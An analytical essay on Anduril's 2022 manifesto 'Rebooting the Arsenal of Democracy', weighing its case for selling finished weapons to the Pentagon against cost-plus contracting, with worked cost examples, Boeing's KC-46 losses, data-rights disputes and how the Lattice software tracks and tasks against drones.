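# Anduril's argument that the Pentagon should buy finished products instead of paying for their development

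## What Anduril proposed in 2022, and the system it was attacking

Anduril Industries is an American weapons company that makes drones, sensor towers, missiles, unmanned submarines and Lattice, a software platform that links them. Anduril argues that companies should develop military technology with their own money and then sell the finished products at a set price to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which took the name Department of War in 2025). It published this argument in June 2022 in a manifesto, "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy".

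Palmer Luckey, Trae Stephens and three colleagues founded Anduril in 2017. Luckey had created the Oculus virtual-reality headset and sold his business to Facebook for about $2 billion; Facebook fired him in March 2017. Stephens was an early employee of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government, and then became an investor at the venture capital firm Founders Fund. He told The Generalist that he looked for a defense start-up to back while he was there and found none. According to Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, he and Luckey had talked for years about a company that would develop weapons in-house and sell them off the shelf. Anduril had just over 1,000 employees when the manifesto came out in 2022. Its revenue was $2.2 billion in 2025, and investors valued it at $61 billion in May 2026. Anduril sells what the manifesto recommends, so its account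 of the problem is also a sales pitch, though it may still be correct.

### Three ways to get a weapon

The Pentagon can have its own people build a system. Scott Sanders, chief growth officer at Forterra, told the research firm Sacra that his unit did this before a mission in the Philippines. It assembled a kit for advising partner forces remotely, using government-owned software, off-the-shelf parts and some of its own code. The kit is now an official program of Special Operations Command.

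The Pentagon gets most of its large weapons by paying contractors to develop them to a specification, a detailed set of requirements that officials write before anyone builds the weapon. It can also buy something that already exists.

Anduril's manifesto mainly criticized paid development to a specification, with little criticism of government engineers. Rodriguez (2022), in *Defense contracting is broken. Here's how to fix it*, a summary of the manifesto for the Niskanen Center think tank, even lists cuts to the Pentagon's in-house research among the causes of stagnation. Anduril's chief executive was less friendly to the state a year later. Schimpf (2023), in *Statement of Brian Schimpf*, told a House subcommittee that the country could not rebuild its arsenal as it did in the 1940s, "through massive new government organizations". He meant wartime agencies and central planning, though,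 more than small teams like Sanders's.

### From requirement to production

To buy a large weapon, a military service first states a need, and officials agree on a requirement, which sets out what a system must do to meet that need. The service must then get money from Congress, which votes funds largely program by program. Planning for each year's budget starts about two years ahead. Next, a program office turns the requirement into a specification, invites written proposals and chooses a contractor. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019), a yearly review by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the three phases of development and manufacture that follow: technology development, system development and production. The process reaches "initial operational capability" when troops have the first usable units. If the threat or the technology changes before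 then, the program may need a new requirement, new money or both.

Anduril blames Robert McNamara for the slowness. McNamara, a former president of Ford, became secretary of defense in 1961 and introduced the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System, which tied spending to multi-year plans. The manifesto, excerpted in *Anduril releases mission document*, a post on the weapons-buying blog Acquisition Talk, calls this "arguably the single most influential defense reform ever enacted". In Anduril's view, McNamara prioritized efficiency and predictability because he did not expect the Soviet Union to produce a technological surprise. According to Rodriguez, before the reforms several teams would work on the same problem by different methods, and competition kept them fast. McNamara's Pentagon cut programs that looked like duplicates, which left each project with a single contractor that worked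 to a detailed specification and had no competitors.

However, Stevenson notes in *McNamara Revolution* that many of the management and budget practices McNamara found in 1961 dated back to the nineteenth century, so the system he replaced was hardly modern. Complaints about delay came quickly. Lofgren (2018), in *Processes of Weapons Systems Innovation*, cites a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 1965 called "Slow-Down in the Pentagon". But the chart in Rodriguez's summary shows development times for military aircraft rising steeply after 1975, more than a decade after the reform, so something else must have contributed. The manifesto itself gives one later cause, the mergers that followed a 1993 dinner at which Deputy Secretary Bill Perry warned defense executives of coming budget cuts. Those mergers left five giant prime contractors, the companies that hold the main contract for a weapon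 and direct the other suppliers.

Anduril's historical examples are also poor evidence for buying finished products from private companies. The manifesto praises the Manhattan Project, which took just over three years, and the Apollo program, which put a man on the moon in under ten. These show that the American state once moved fast, but both were enormous government projects carried out at public expense.

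### What the manifesto asks for

The manifesto names five sources of failure. Defense companies follow a lengthy bureaucratic process, work from onerous specifications, spend little on research of their own and put winning proposals ahead of performance, and the system tolerates prolonged failure. Stephens (2022), in *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, an essay in *War on the Rocks* that shares the manifesto's title, describes how these combine. The contractor waits for instructions. Taxpayers reimburse its hours long before anything works. When the schedule slips, the government can cancel and write off billions, or pay more and hope. (How the type of contract shapes a company's behavior is a large subject of its own.)

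Against this Anduril sets four principles:

- Outpace the threat. The company develops a product before the Pentagon orders it, so that much of the work is over by the time a formal requirement exists.
- Build to the mission, not to the specification. The Pentagon would describe a problem, such as hostile drones over a base, and leave the company to decide what to build.
- Software first. The company releases a basic working version early, sees where it fails in use and keeps changing it.
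- Control defense budgets. Unmanned machines, private research money and more competitors are supposed to bring costs down.

Eric Lofgren, who writes the blog, found the last of these "a bit confusing" and took it to mean that a company spending its own money has reason to spend less. Stephens means something broader, since he also counts on new entrants and on machines taking over dull and dangerous jobs.

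The recommendations come in five groups. Some would change a great deal, and one is little more than a heading.

- Software programs. The Pentagon would create large programs for its main software needs and award prime contracts to software companies. It would also bring its buying rules closer to commercial practice.
- Competitions on merit. Companies would show working systems instead of submitting paper proposals. The winner would quickly get a contract worth having, and would have to win it again when the Pentagon reopened the competition. Officials would judge a program by what it delivered.
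- Data rights, meaning the government's legal rights to use, change and share the software and designs it pays for. Vendors would keep more on small programs and give up more on large ones. The government's rights would cover a defined use, and vendors would have to meet shared technical standards so that their products connect with others'. They could also offer software as a subscription, and officials would have to weigh what broad rights cost as well as what they bring.
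- The "valley of death", the gap between a successful prototype and a production contract, in which a small company can run out of money. Anduril wants looser contracting timelines to get companies across.
- Existing programs. Anduril wants the Pentagon to make more use of them, which presumably means putting new products into programs that already have funding.

In Acquisition Talk's *New approaches to intellectual property with Babak Siavoshy* (2022), Anduril's Siavoshy proposed a sliding scale for data rights. It would favor the contractor while the government's commitment is "small", which he suggested might mean up to $20 million or $50 million.

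Lofgren's main objection, in Acquisition Talk, is that Anduril blames McNamara's budgeting system but recommends nothing to replace it. He wanted flexible funds, organized around a capability, that the officials in charge of a group of programs could shift between projects as results came in. This seems right, since looser contracting timelines help only if there is money for the contract. Funding matters more for Anduril's model than for the old one, because a company with a finished product gets nothing until there is a budget line to buy it, while a contractor working under a development contract is paid during the budget process.

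Schimpf later partly addressed this point by praising a pilot scheme for funding software more flexibly and asking Congress to let officials "rapidly align resources to reward success". Bigger changes to the budget process came in 2025.

### Where the figures come from

Stephens supports the diagnosis with three statistics that people have kept citing in arguments about defense buying. Each has some basis but leaves out something important.

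He writes that defense companies spend 1 to 4 percent of revenue on internal research and development, against 10 to 20 percent at major technology companies and 40 percent or more at start-ups. The range is hard to trace to an official source, but company accounts fit it. The Generalist puts Boeing's 2021 research spending at $2.2 billion, about 3.5 percent of revenue, and Northrop Grumman's at a similar share, while Alphabet spent more than 12 percent and Meta 21. Boeing also makes airliners, so it is an imperfect stand-in for the weapons business. The defense figure omits research that the customer pays for, so a prime contractor can do a great deal of development under government contract and still report a tiny internal budget. The statistic is therefore good evidence of who carries the risk of development, but weak evidence of how much gets done.

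The claim that nearly two-thirds of major weapons contracts have just one bidder is easier to trace. The Generalist credits the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, and the number very likely began with GAO, which found in 2019 that the Pentagon had awarded 123 of 183 major contracts, or 67 percent, without competition. That is slightly different from holding a competition that draws only one bidder.

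The Pentagon competed 81 percent of the research and development awards but barely 15 percent of the procurement awards. Companies compete to develop a new weapon, but the winner tends to keep the production work because the government goes back to the original manufacturer. This supports Anduril's call to reopen large programs to competition, though it also undercuts the idea that companies in the industry don't compete at all. GAO drew its sample from reports that exclude firm-fixed-price contracts, in which the parties agree on the price in advance, so the sample could not include the purchases most like the ones Anduril recommends. GAO also lists the government's lack of data rights among the causes of low competition, which is in tension with Anduril's proposal that the government demand fewer of those rights on small programs.

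The third statistic is that the United States takes 16 years on average to turn an idea into a usable capability, while China takes under seven. Stephens attributes it to Mike Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and Acquisition Talk's *China iterates twice as fast through military development and fielding cycles* (2021) also attributes both numbers to him. Griffin certainly used the American figure. *The Need to Ramp Up Acquisition Speed* (Ellison, 2018) reports that he told an audience in August 2018 that the average program took 16.5 years from stated need to initial capability. That average included NASA's programs as well as the Pentagon's, and excluded cancelled programs.

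The figure for China is less reliable. *Speedier Acquisition Needed to Stay Competitive, Defense Official Says* (Ferdinando, 2018) reports that in March 2018 Griffin put China's time at two to three years. That estimate and "under seven" can both be true if they measure different things, but a figure that changes this much within a year is a rough impression.

Other measures of how long American programs take are lower. GAO reported an average of 121.9 months to initial capability, about ten years, for the 82 major programs it reviewed in 2019. Programs begun since 2010 averaged 93.7 months, just under eight years, although many had yet to deliver and their dates could still slip. Griffin counted from the statement of need, so part of the gap may be the years officials spend agreeing on what they want before a program formally exists.

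The United States seems to be slow, and nobody seems to have measured the ratio well.

Even a reliable ratio would not support buying finished products, because China's system is state-directed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) attributes that system's speed to centralized decisions, government control over private companies and the absence of a large legacy force to maintain. In the testimony *The Chinese Acquisition Process*, RAND researcher Curriden (2023) judges that it can produce advanced weapons "given enough time, money, and clear operational tasks", which sounds much like the method Anduril wants the Pentagon to abandon. Griffin's remedy was to consult fewer people and let individuals decide.

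### Buying at scale, and designing for the factory

By 2023 Anduril had shifted its emphasis from invention to volume. Schimpf told the subcommittee that it had never been easier for a new company to get research or prototype money, and that the hard part was now getting from prototype to production. He wanted the government to innovate by "buying at scale", arguing that companies would invest their own money to compete for large production orders if the Pentagon placed them regularly. He proposed product "bake-offs", in which companies bring developed systems and the best one wins a substantial contract.

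Schimpf also limited the proposal in a way that the manifesto's rhetoric tends to obscure. He said there will never be a true marketplace for aircraft carriers, but there can be one for sensors, satellite constellations, unmanned undersea vehicles, air defenses and precision munitions. Anduril was promising smaller systems of this kind, which it said industry could produce at scale within 18 to 24 months. The product model is therefore a proposal for part of the arsenal, and the 16-year average is the wrong comparison for it because that average includes the biggest and most complex programs.

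Brose (2024), in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, extended the argument to manufacturing. Anduril's chief strategy officer told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that American weapons are hard to mass-produce because of how engineers design them, and that no later improvement in manufacturing can fix this. He dated the problem to the end of the Cold War, thirty years after McNamara, when planners stopped expecting heavy losses and settled for small numbers of superb machines.

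He proposed simple, modular designs, commercial parts and assembly by ordinary workers. For an Air Force test vehicle, Anduril replaced the usual cast-metal fuel tank with one made by a process used for large toys, and formed the airframe with the kind of heated press used to make fiberglass bathtubs. Its Fury unmanned fighter has a commercial engine and simple mechanical fasteners. Brose said that Anduril could make nearly 90 percent of its products from commercially available components, the company's own figure.

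Brose's favorite comparison is less convincing. He said one Tesla factory makes four to five thousand cars a week at $37,000 each, while the JASSM-ER, an air-launched cruise missile, is made at a rate of 525 a year and costs $1.35 million each. Design explains some of the difference, but Tesla also sells to millions of drivers, while the missile has one main customer, which orders a few hundred. Brose himself testified that the Pentagon's 2024 budget request covered just 34 Tomahawk missiles. No manufacturer would build a high-volume line for an order like that, so his plan depends on Schimpf's, because the large orders have to come, or at least look likely, before the cheap designs pay off.

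Brose announced that Anduril would put hundreds of millions of dollars into Arsenal-1, a factory of up to 5 million square feet meant to build tens of thousands of autonomous vehicles and weapons a year. He said Anduril expected the United States and allied governments to invest alongside it in later factories.

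## Who pays for development: the case against cost-plus contracts

Luckey has complained about cost-plus contracts for years. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays a company's allowable costs and adds a fee as profit, so it carries the risk that the work will take longer or cost more than expected. Luckey thinks this gives the company little reason to work quickly or keep costs down.

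Anduril's Palmer Luckey told a Starburst Accelerator audience that cost-plus contracts do not suit computer vision, networking or artificial intelligence, and often penalize people who find faster ways of working, Pat Host reported for Janes in *Anduril's Luckey seeks to break the Pentagon's cost-plus contracting model*. On *60 Minutes* in 2025, Luckey called Anduril "not a defense contractor, but a defense products company". The difference, according to CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, is that contractors get paid whether or not the work succeeds.

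In a Hoover Institution interview recorded on 7 May 2026, he said more bluntly that if a contractor turns a $6 million item into a $3 million one, "you're literally just losing money", because the fee shrinks with the cost. He compared this to a home renovation in which the builder earns more the longer the job takes. Finishing early is also a problem, since the contractor may have to lay off staff whom the government no longer pays for, while Anduril can move its people to another product.

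Stephens focuses more on who deserves the profit. In Acquisition Talk's *The next generation of defense primes with Matt Steckman and Trae Stephens* (2023), a podcast interview, he accepted that a contractor should earn a low margin if the government has paid for all the research, but argued that a company that risks its own money should get a share of the value it creates. He said a customer who gains $10 million a year from software will happily pay $1 million for it, even though another copy costs the seller almost nothing. Anduril wanted the 40 to 50 percent margins that many commercial hardware companies earn, rather than the 80 percent margins of software companies.

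He thinks the primes have settled for small, safe profits that rise with the defense budget. In 2026 he went further and asked Arena whether the Air Force's $20 billion development contract for the F-47 fighter was a real contract or "TARP funding for Boeing", a reference to the 2008 bank bailout. He cited the timing of the award and the poor state of Boeing's other defense programs.

### What a company earns under each arrangement

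- Cost-plus with a fixed fee: profit = F, where F is the fee.
- Fixed price: profit = P − C, where P is the agreed price and C is what the work costs.
- Product model: expected profit = q·n·(p − c) − R. Here R is what the company spends on development, q is the chance of a sale, n is the number of units, p is the price of each and c is the cost of making it.

Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, a contractor earns the same profit whether or not it controls its costs. Under a fixed-price contract, the company keeps every dollar it saves as profit. The product model keeps that incentive and adds another, because the company also pays for development and loses that money if nobody buys the product.

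In the podcast interview, Matthew Steckman, then Anduril's chief revenue officer, said he wanted a company charging $100 million at a 50 percent margin to be able to beat a rival charging $500 million at 10 percent. Both would make $50 million, but an official who looked only at margins would choose the rival and pay $400 million more. Lofgren, the interviewer and a former Pentagon cost estimator, said the Pentagon's estimators priced hardware by the pound and software by the line of code. That method produces a low cost estimate for a design that does more with less material or code.

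### Luckey's $6 million example

Congress has banned the kind of contract Luckey describes, in which the fee rises and falls with the cost. The U.S. Code's *Contracts awarded using procedures other than sealed-bid procedures* bars the Pentagon from paying a fee set as a percentage of what the contractor ends up spending, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation extends the ban to subcontracts. The two sides can instead agree at the start on a fixed fee of up to 15 percent of the *estimated* cost for research and development, or up to 10 percent for most other work.

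Suppose the Pentagon and a company estimate that an item will cost $6 million and agree on a fee of $600,000. The company collects that $600,000 whether the cost falls to $3 million or grows to $9 million. If the cost falls to $3 million, its profit rises from 10 percent of cost to 20 percent. It doesn't lose any profit by saving money, at least on that contract.

Luckey has a better case over several contracts. The next time the Pentagon buys the item, officials will start from the $3 million it actually cost, and a 10 percent fee on that is $300,000. A company that expects this will hesitate to halve its costs. It also has reason to negotiate a high first estimate and to welcome changes to the work, since those changes can raise the fee. Reimbursement also covers salaries, which matters to a company with thousands of engineers even when the fee doesn't change.

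The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.306 Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* largely supports the case against cost-plus contracts. It says the arrangement gives a contractor "only a minimum incentive to control costs", and recommends it for research and early exploration, where the risk might otherwise put companies off.

The Pentagon can also write cost-plus contracts that reward saving. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.405-1 Cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts* (2025), the parties set a target cost and a target fee. Within limits, the fee rises if the company spends less than the target cost and falls if it spends more. If the formula gave the company 20 cents of every dollar saved, halving a $6 million cost would earn it an extra $600,000, provided the maximum fee allowed it. Luckey's claim is wrong for contracts like these, although 20 cents is a weaker incentive than the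 whole dollar the company would keep under a fixed price.

### Moving the risk does not by itself save money

In *A turning point at the Pentagon* (Mathews, 2026), Steckman told Fortune that Anduril's goal was "to take the risk out of the government's hands and into industry". A company that takes on a risk will want payment for it, so taxpayers may save less than this suggests.

Suppose a hypothetical drone costs $200 million to develop and $1 million each to make, and there is an even chance that the Pentagon will buy 400 of them. A company that develops the drone privately breaks even, on average, at a price p per drone where ½ × 400 × (p − $1 million) = $200 million, so p is $2 million. The table compares this with an arrangement in which the Pentagon pays the cost of development and production, with no fee.

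| | Pentagon buys 400 | Pentagon buys none | Expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon pays for development | $600m | $200m | $400m |
| Company pays, and charges $2m each | $800m | $0 | $400m |

The Pentagon loses nothing when the drone fails, but pays for that protection when the drone succeeds. On average it saves nothing.

The example also makes Anduril's margins look more reasonable. Luckey told the Hoover audience that Anduril makes about 40 percent on its most mature products. The drone company in the example has a 50 percent margin on every unit it sells but makes no profit on average, because its successes have to pay for its failures. A high margin is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon is overpaying.

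Any saving has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from better incentives. If the company is careful with its own money, develops the drone for $150 million and makes each one for $800,000, the break-even price falls to $1.55 million and the expected bill to $310 million. But investors want a return. If they require one and a half times their development money back on average, the expected bill rises to $385 million, which eliminates most of the saving.

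Competition can push prices down, but it also duplicates research. Suppose the Pentagon is certain to buy 400 drones that cost $1 million each to build, and two companies each spend $200 million on development to try to win the order. Each has an even chance, so each has to charge $2 million a drone to break even on average, and the Pentagon pays $800 million. A single contractor working at cost would have charged $600 million. Competition may well be worth it, but it has to make the drone better or cheaper by enough to cover the second company's research.

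Investors might also absorb losses. If the company sold its drone for $1.5 million, the Pentagon's expected bill would fall to $300 million and the investors would lose $100 million on average. Taxpayers would really save money, for as long as the investors stayed optimistic. Luckey is relying on patient investors. He says Anduril puts all its revenue back into research, and cites how long Amazon's shareholders went without profits. He also admits that Anduril will someday have to do other things with the money.

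The Pentagon had something closer to the product model in the 1950s. According to Lofgren, aerospace companies at the time spent 19 percent of their revenue on research they funded themselves. Officials disliked companies losing money on research and making it back in production, and preferred to pay a single developer a steady profit.

### Boeing's tanker

A fixed price works badly when nobody knows what the work will cost. The standard example is the KC-46, a refueling tanker that Boeing builds for the Air Force from its 767 airliner. The 2011 contract had a fixed-price incentive structure worth $4.4 billion to $4.9 billion, according to Mathews. The remote vision and fuel systems later had problems, which Boeing had to pay for.

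Estimates of the financial damage differ. The Aviationist's *Boeing Records $565 Million Loss on KC-46 Tanker Program* (2026) puts Boeing's losses at more than $7 billion, Defense News' *Boeing reports $565M loss on KC-46 as firm looks forward to repricing* (2026) puts them at more than $8 billion, and Everstine, in *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge*, gives a total overrun of $9.55 billion. Boeing took the $565 million charge some fifteen years into the contract. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boeing Takes First KC-46 Charge Since 2024* attributes it partly to rising costs on the 767, the part of the tanker that Boeing should have understood best.

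Taxpayers got the KC-46 tankers at well below cost, but a fixed price protects the government only until the contract runs out, and by then the supplier may have no rival. The Air Force bought the last batch under the 2011 contract in November 2026, paying $2.82 billion for 15 aircraft (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force buys final KC-46 lot under Boeing's original tanker deal*). It plans to buy more without a competition, and Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, is looking forward to the chance to "reprice".

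Boeing has also lost money on programs other than the tanker. Defense One's *Boeing's defense unit to eat $1.7 billion in fourth quarter* (2025) lists losses on five Boeing programs and attributes them to fixed-price contracts. The defense unit lost nearly $5 billion in 2024. These losses complicate Stephens's remark about a bailout. If the F-47 did rescue Boeing's defense business, fixed-price contracts were a large part of the reason it needed rescuing.

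Anduril has a good reply, which is that Boeing agreed a price for the KC-46 tanker before developing it. Under the product model, a company develops the product first, so it knows its costs when it quotes a price. This answers much of the objection, as long as the product really is finished. Luckey's own showpiece, the Fury unmanned fighter, only partly fits the model. He says Anduril put $900 million of its own money into the aircraft and its factory, but the Fury first flew 556 days after Anduril signed the Air Force contract.

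A simple comparison of cost growth under cost-plus and fixed-price contracts would be misleading. Under Subpart 16.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, officials should prefer fixed-price incentive contracts to cost-plus ones when costs and requirements are reasonably certain. The uncertain work goes to cost-plus contracts, so those programs would probably overrun more even if the type of contract didn't change anyone's behavior.

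Whether a program is over budget also depends on whether one counts the contractor's costs or the government's. Boeing is converting the next Air Force One jets at a firm fixed price and has absorbed more than $3 billion in losses, according to TWZ's *Boeing Has Now Eaten $3B In Air Force One Cost Overruns*. Judged by public spending alone, though, the program is well under control. GAO found that the government's estimated cost had risen 5.5 percent, from $6.263 billion in December 2018 to $6.608 billion.

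Policy has moved both away from fixed prices and toward them. In December 2024 Congress decided that a Pentagon cost-plus contract to develop a major system may include fixed-price options for only one early production lot, unless a senior official grants a waiver. Presumably legislators thought that nobody could price later lots so soon. On 30 April 2026 President Trump made fixed prices the default across the government, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026). The head of the Pentagon, or an appointee, must now approve other types of contract above $100 million.

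However, the order exempts research and the pre-production development of major systems from that approval, which is the work Anduril complains about most. The order's spending figure, about $120 billion in fiscal 2024, is for consulting contracts. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *New Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price Contracting* (2026) that much depends on how agencies apply the order until formal rules arrive. Another firm, Faegre Drinker, notes in *New Executive Order Directs Federal Agencies to Default to Firm Fixed-Price Contracts* (2026) that earlier administrations had "mixed results" with similar policies.

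### Seeing the seller's costs

When the Pentagon makes a large purchase from one company without competition, it normally requires certified cost data, a breakdown of what the labor and materials will cost. Lofgren suggested to Steckman that this could make the product model unworkable, because officials would ignore what the company had already spent on development and pay the cost of making the item plus perhaps 10 percent. The hypothetical drone would then sell for $1.1 million. Even if the Pentagon bought all 400, the company would recover only $40 million of the $200 million it spent on development.

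Commercial products are exempt from this requirement, and Lattice has been bought as one. Defense Daily lists a $99 million fixed-price contract that the Air Force's innovation unit awarded without competition for prototyping work with Lattice, and the contracts database HigherGov records it as a commercial purchase with one bidder. In such a case the Pentagon has neither a rival's price nor certified costs to go on. It can still compare past prices or ask for other information, but the company knows far more than the buyer does.

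Steckman's answer is a contest between working systems, much like Schimpf's bake-offs. He argues that the Pentagon could then see what it was getting for the price and need not worry about the margin. This seems right where there is competition, but not every order is competed. An Army order of May 2026, worth up to $4.76 million, paid Anduril to connect Lattice to another system for counter-drone work. According to HigherGov, it was not competed because the government believed only one company could do the job. The sum is small, but more orders like it are likely once a customer depends on a company's software. The U.S. Army says its broader agreement with Anduril "will not substitute for competition on any future programs".

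Value pricing also gets harder when the product is a service. Steckman described deals in which a customer pays a fixed fee to have a base defended against drones, and Anduril keeps upgrading the equipment as the threat changes. The Pentagon then doesn't need a new contract for every new kind of drone. But a company on a fixed fee can profit by upgrading less, so the agreement needs good performance measures.

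### Who else gets help with research

Anduril's comparison of its research spending with the primes' leaves out some public money on both sides. Luckey said that the government matches much of what other defense companies spend on internal research. Lofgren explained that the companies include this research, and the cost of preparing bids, in the overhead they charge on government contracts. He called it a "zero risk" investment for them, which is too strong, because a company needs enough contracts to spread the overhead across, which established contractors have but start-ups usually do not.

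Suppose the Pentagon repays half of the drone's $200 million development cost in this way. The company breaks even at $1.5 million a unit and can undercut a rival that needs $2 million. The Pentagon's expected bill is still $400 million, with $300 million for drones and $100 million hidden in the overhead on other contracts. Anduril's complaint is fair because officials comparing the two prices would think the subsidized drone was cheaper.

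Anduril may fund most of its development with what it calls "our own money," but it also receives public research money. The Air Force paid the first $8.4 million of that $99 million Lattice contract out of its research and development budget.

### Selling to one main buyer

Once a company has spent its development money, any price above the cost of production is better than no sale. A buyer without competitors can take advantage of this. The Pentagon could offer $1.1 million for the finished drone, and the company would be better off accepting. A company that expects this will not develop the drone.

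The Pentagon can reduce the problem by committing early. Steckman praised the Army's competition for TITAN, a vehicle-mounted ground station, because the Army told the contestants roughly how many it would buy and at what cost, and then tested their prototypes. Companies could see that the investment might be profitable. The Army also covered part of the development cost, so this was a compromise between the two models. Sales to allies also help, because they increase the number of units sold without waiting for U.S. orders.

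At the Starburst event, Luckey advised entrepreneurs to build things the Pentagon does not yet know it needs, because it is probably not paying anyone to develop something it thinks is impossible. This may be the best reason for private development, and it is unrelated to cost, though such products also have the least certain buyers.

Luckey agrees with Schimpf that the model does not suit aircraft carriers, which cost about $14 billion and have no second buyer. At the Hoover event he also excluded nuclear weapons and some defenses against biological weapons, where a private laboratory might profit if the threat escaped.

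Steckman said in 2023 that Anduril would try to talk officials into alternatives to cost-plus contracts but would not always succeed, and that it would sometimes accept a lower margin to get into a very large program. "We have no choice but to do these contracts", he said, if Anduril wanted a part in major defense programs.

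## Lattice, the OpenAI partnership and who controls the software

The Pentagon owns a finished drone that it buys at a set price, but when it buys software it usually gets a licence, and the seller keeps changing the product after the sale. This makes Lattice the hardest case for Anduril's argument. It is also the most important one, since Schimpf told Congress that Lattice "underpins all our products". Lattice also underpins the Army's new command network, according to *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026).

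### Following one drone

Two Anduril developer guides, *Entities overview* and *Tasks overview*, together with trade reporting, give a fair idea of what happens when a small drone flies toward an American base.

1. Sensors report. A radar detects something moving, a camera picks out a shape and a radio receiver finds a control signal. Each detection becomes a data record, which Anduril calls an entity. The radar may supply a position without a type, and Lattice accepts the incomplete record.
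2. The software merges the reports into one "track", Anduril's word for any contact that friendly forces don't control. Lattice computers on the same network pass the track to each other, so a guard post and a command center end up with the same map.
3. Lattice classifies the track. An operator who knows better can override the software, for instance by marking the track hostile, and the change spreads to the other computers.
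4. Lattice alerts the operator and, as Janes reports, presents options for stopping or engaging the intruder.
5. A person picks one.
6. Lattice sends a task to an interceptor. Every machine has a catalog of the tasks it can perform, and Anduril tells developers that Lattice will not send a task missing from the catalog. The interceptor reports its progress and finally marks the task as a success or a failure.

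Software does every step except the fifth, approving the shot, and the general task format doesn't guarantee that a person will do that one. Each task carries a record of what created it, which can be an operator or a connected program. Whether a human approves the shot therefore depends on how the customer configures the system and on the military's rules. Janes reports that the Army's counter-drone version includes "automated fire-control capabilities", but fire control covers aiming and timing, which can be automated without letting a machine decide to shoot.

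Speed makes human review harder. A drone detected 2 km away and flying at 100 km/h arrives in 72 seconds, long enough for an operator to look at the camera feed and decide. If twenty arrive together, one operator has 3.6 seconds for each. In its announcement in COTS Journal, *IATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*, Anduril promises everything from detection to engagement "in seconds", a pace at which a person can approve the software's recommendations but can hardly check them.

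### Why good software might make sensors cheaper

Brose told Congress that Lattice lets Anduril replace expensive air-defense sensors with cheap commercial ones. He argued that the military has few trained air defenders, so it can operate few sensors, and each one needs a long range. If software can monitor the data, the number of sensors no longer depends on the number of operators, and many mediocre sensors can replace one excellent one.

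The arithmetic can work. Suppose an expensive radar spots 90 percent of drones. A cheap sensor spots only 60 percent, and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when nothing is there. Five cheap sensors watch the same patch of sky, and the software declares a drone when at least two of them agree. If each sensor detects a drone with probability p and there are n of them, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

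With these numbers, the five sensors catch 91 percent of drones, slightly more than the expensive radar. The same formula puts false alarms at about 2 percent, less than half the rate of a single cheap sensor.

However, this assumes that the sensors fail independently, and often they won't. Fog affects every camera at once, and no radio receiver can detect a drone that sends no radio signal. Mixing types of sensor helps, which is partly why merging the data matters. Shorter range is also a problem, because a sensor with half the range covers a quarter of the area. Matching the expensive radar would then take four times as many sites, with five sensors at each. To save money, each cheap sensor would have to cost less than a twentieth as much as the radar, even before counting the cost of the sites, network and software.

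That seems achievable for some commercial cameras and small radars. But if Brose is right, much of an air-defense system's value moves from the sensors, which the Pentagon owns and could buy from someone else, to Lattice.

### What a software buyer gets

Anduril makes its fullest argument about data rights in a company blog post, which Future published in abridged form as *Data rights stifle innovation in the DoD*. The post describes four standard arrangements and criticizes all of them to some degree.

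| Type of rights | What the government may do | Anduril's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Use and modify the software on one computer | Treats code like a physical object |
| Commercial licence | Whatever the seller's standard terms allow | Fits poorly when the seller must adapt the product for military use |
| Government purpose | Give the code to any contractor, for government work | A rival can take over the product |
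| Unlimited | Give the code to anyone for any purpose | Even commercial competitors can get it |

Government purpose rights become unlimited after five years. Officials like these broad rights because a supplier that knows it can be replaced has to treat the government fairly. Anduril agrees that lock-in is a legitimate concern, given "DoD's history of being bilked by major defense contractors", but argues that demanding such rights deters good software companies.

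It illustrates this with an invented Company A, which adapts its own commercial software for a $3 million military prototype and agrees to government purpose rights. The prototype works well, but a new official then invites other companies to bid on the next phase using Company A's code, and a traditional contractor wins with low hourly rates. The program collapses after six years and $500 million.

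The first half of the story is persuasive, since few companies would pay to develop a product that the Pentagon may hand to a rival. The second half depends on the replacement contractor being incompetent and working under a cost-plus contract. If that contractor had done a good job for less, the same rights would have saved taxpayers money.

Anduril also describes how a vendor can abuse the data rights rules. The government's rights depend on what it funded, so a vendor can pay for one small but critical component itself, claim it and lock the government into a system that taxpayers mostly financed. Officials call the result "Swiss cheese data rights". Anduril rightly presents this as a trick, but a company that follows the product model pays for nearly everything itself, which leaves the government with few data rights.

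The manifesto's answer was narrower rights, open interfaces and software as a service. An interface is the set of rules programs use to exchange data. Anduril argued that owning code doesn't guarantee compatibility, since the Pentagon already owns many custom systems that are, in the blog post's words, "utterly impossible to integrate with". It proposed a pilot program to compare costs, speed and lock-in under different kinds of rights. This would have been a good way to settle the matter if someone other than Anduril measured the results.

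### The case for owning the code, or at least the interfaces

A buyer that cannot change its own software has to trust the seller to fix faults, keep up with new threats, stay in business and give an accurate account of how well the product works. With the source code, government engineers could look for security holes or find out why the software mistook a bird for a drone. They could also make an urgent change in wartime without waiting for a company. A special operations unit assembled its own kit for the Philippines using government-owned software, which suggests that the military can sometimes do this.

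The cost of switching suppliers also affects the price the Pentagon pays. Suppose a rival offers equally good software for $20 million a year, but switching would cost $100 million in new connections, testing and training. Spread over a five-year contract, that adds $20 million a year to the rival's price, so the current supplier can charge nearly $40 million a year before the Pentagon would leave. If shared interfaces cut the switching cost to $25 million, that limit falls to about $25 million a year. Congress's auditors had a similar problem in mind when they listed missing data rights among the causes of weak competition.

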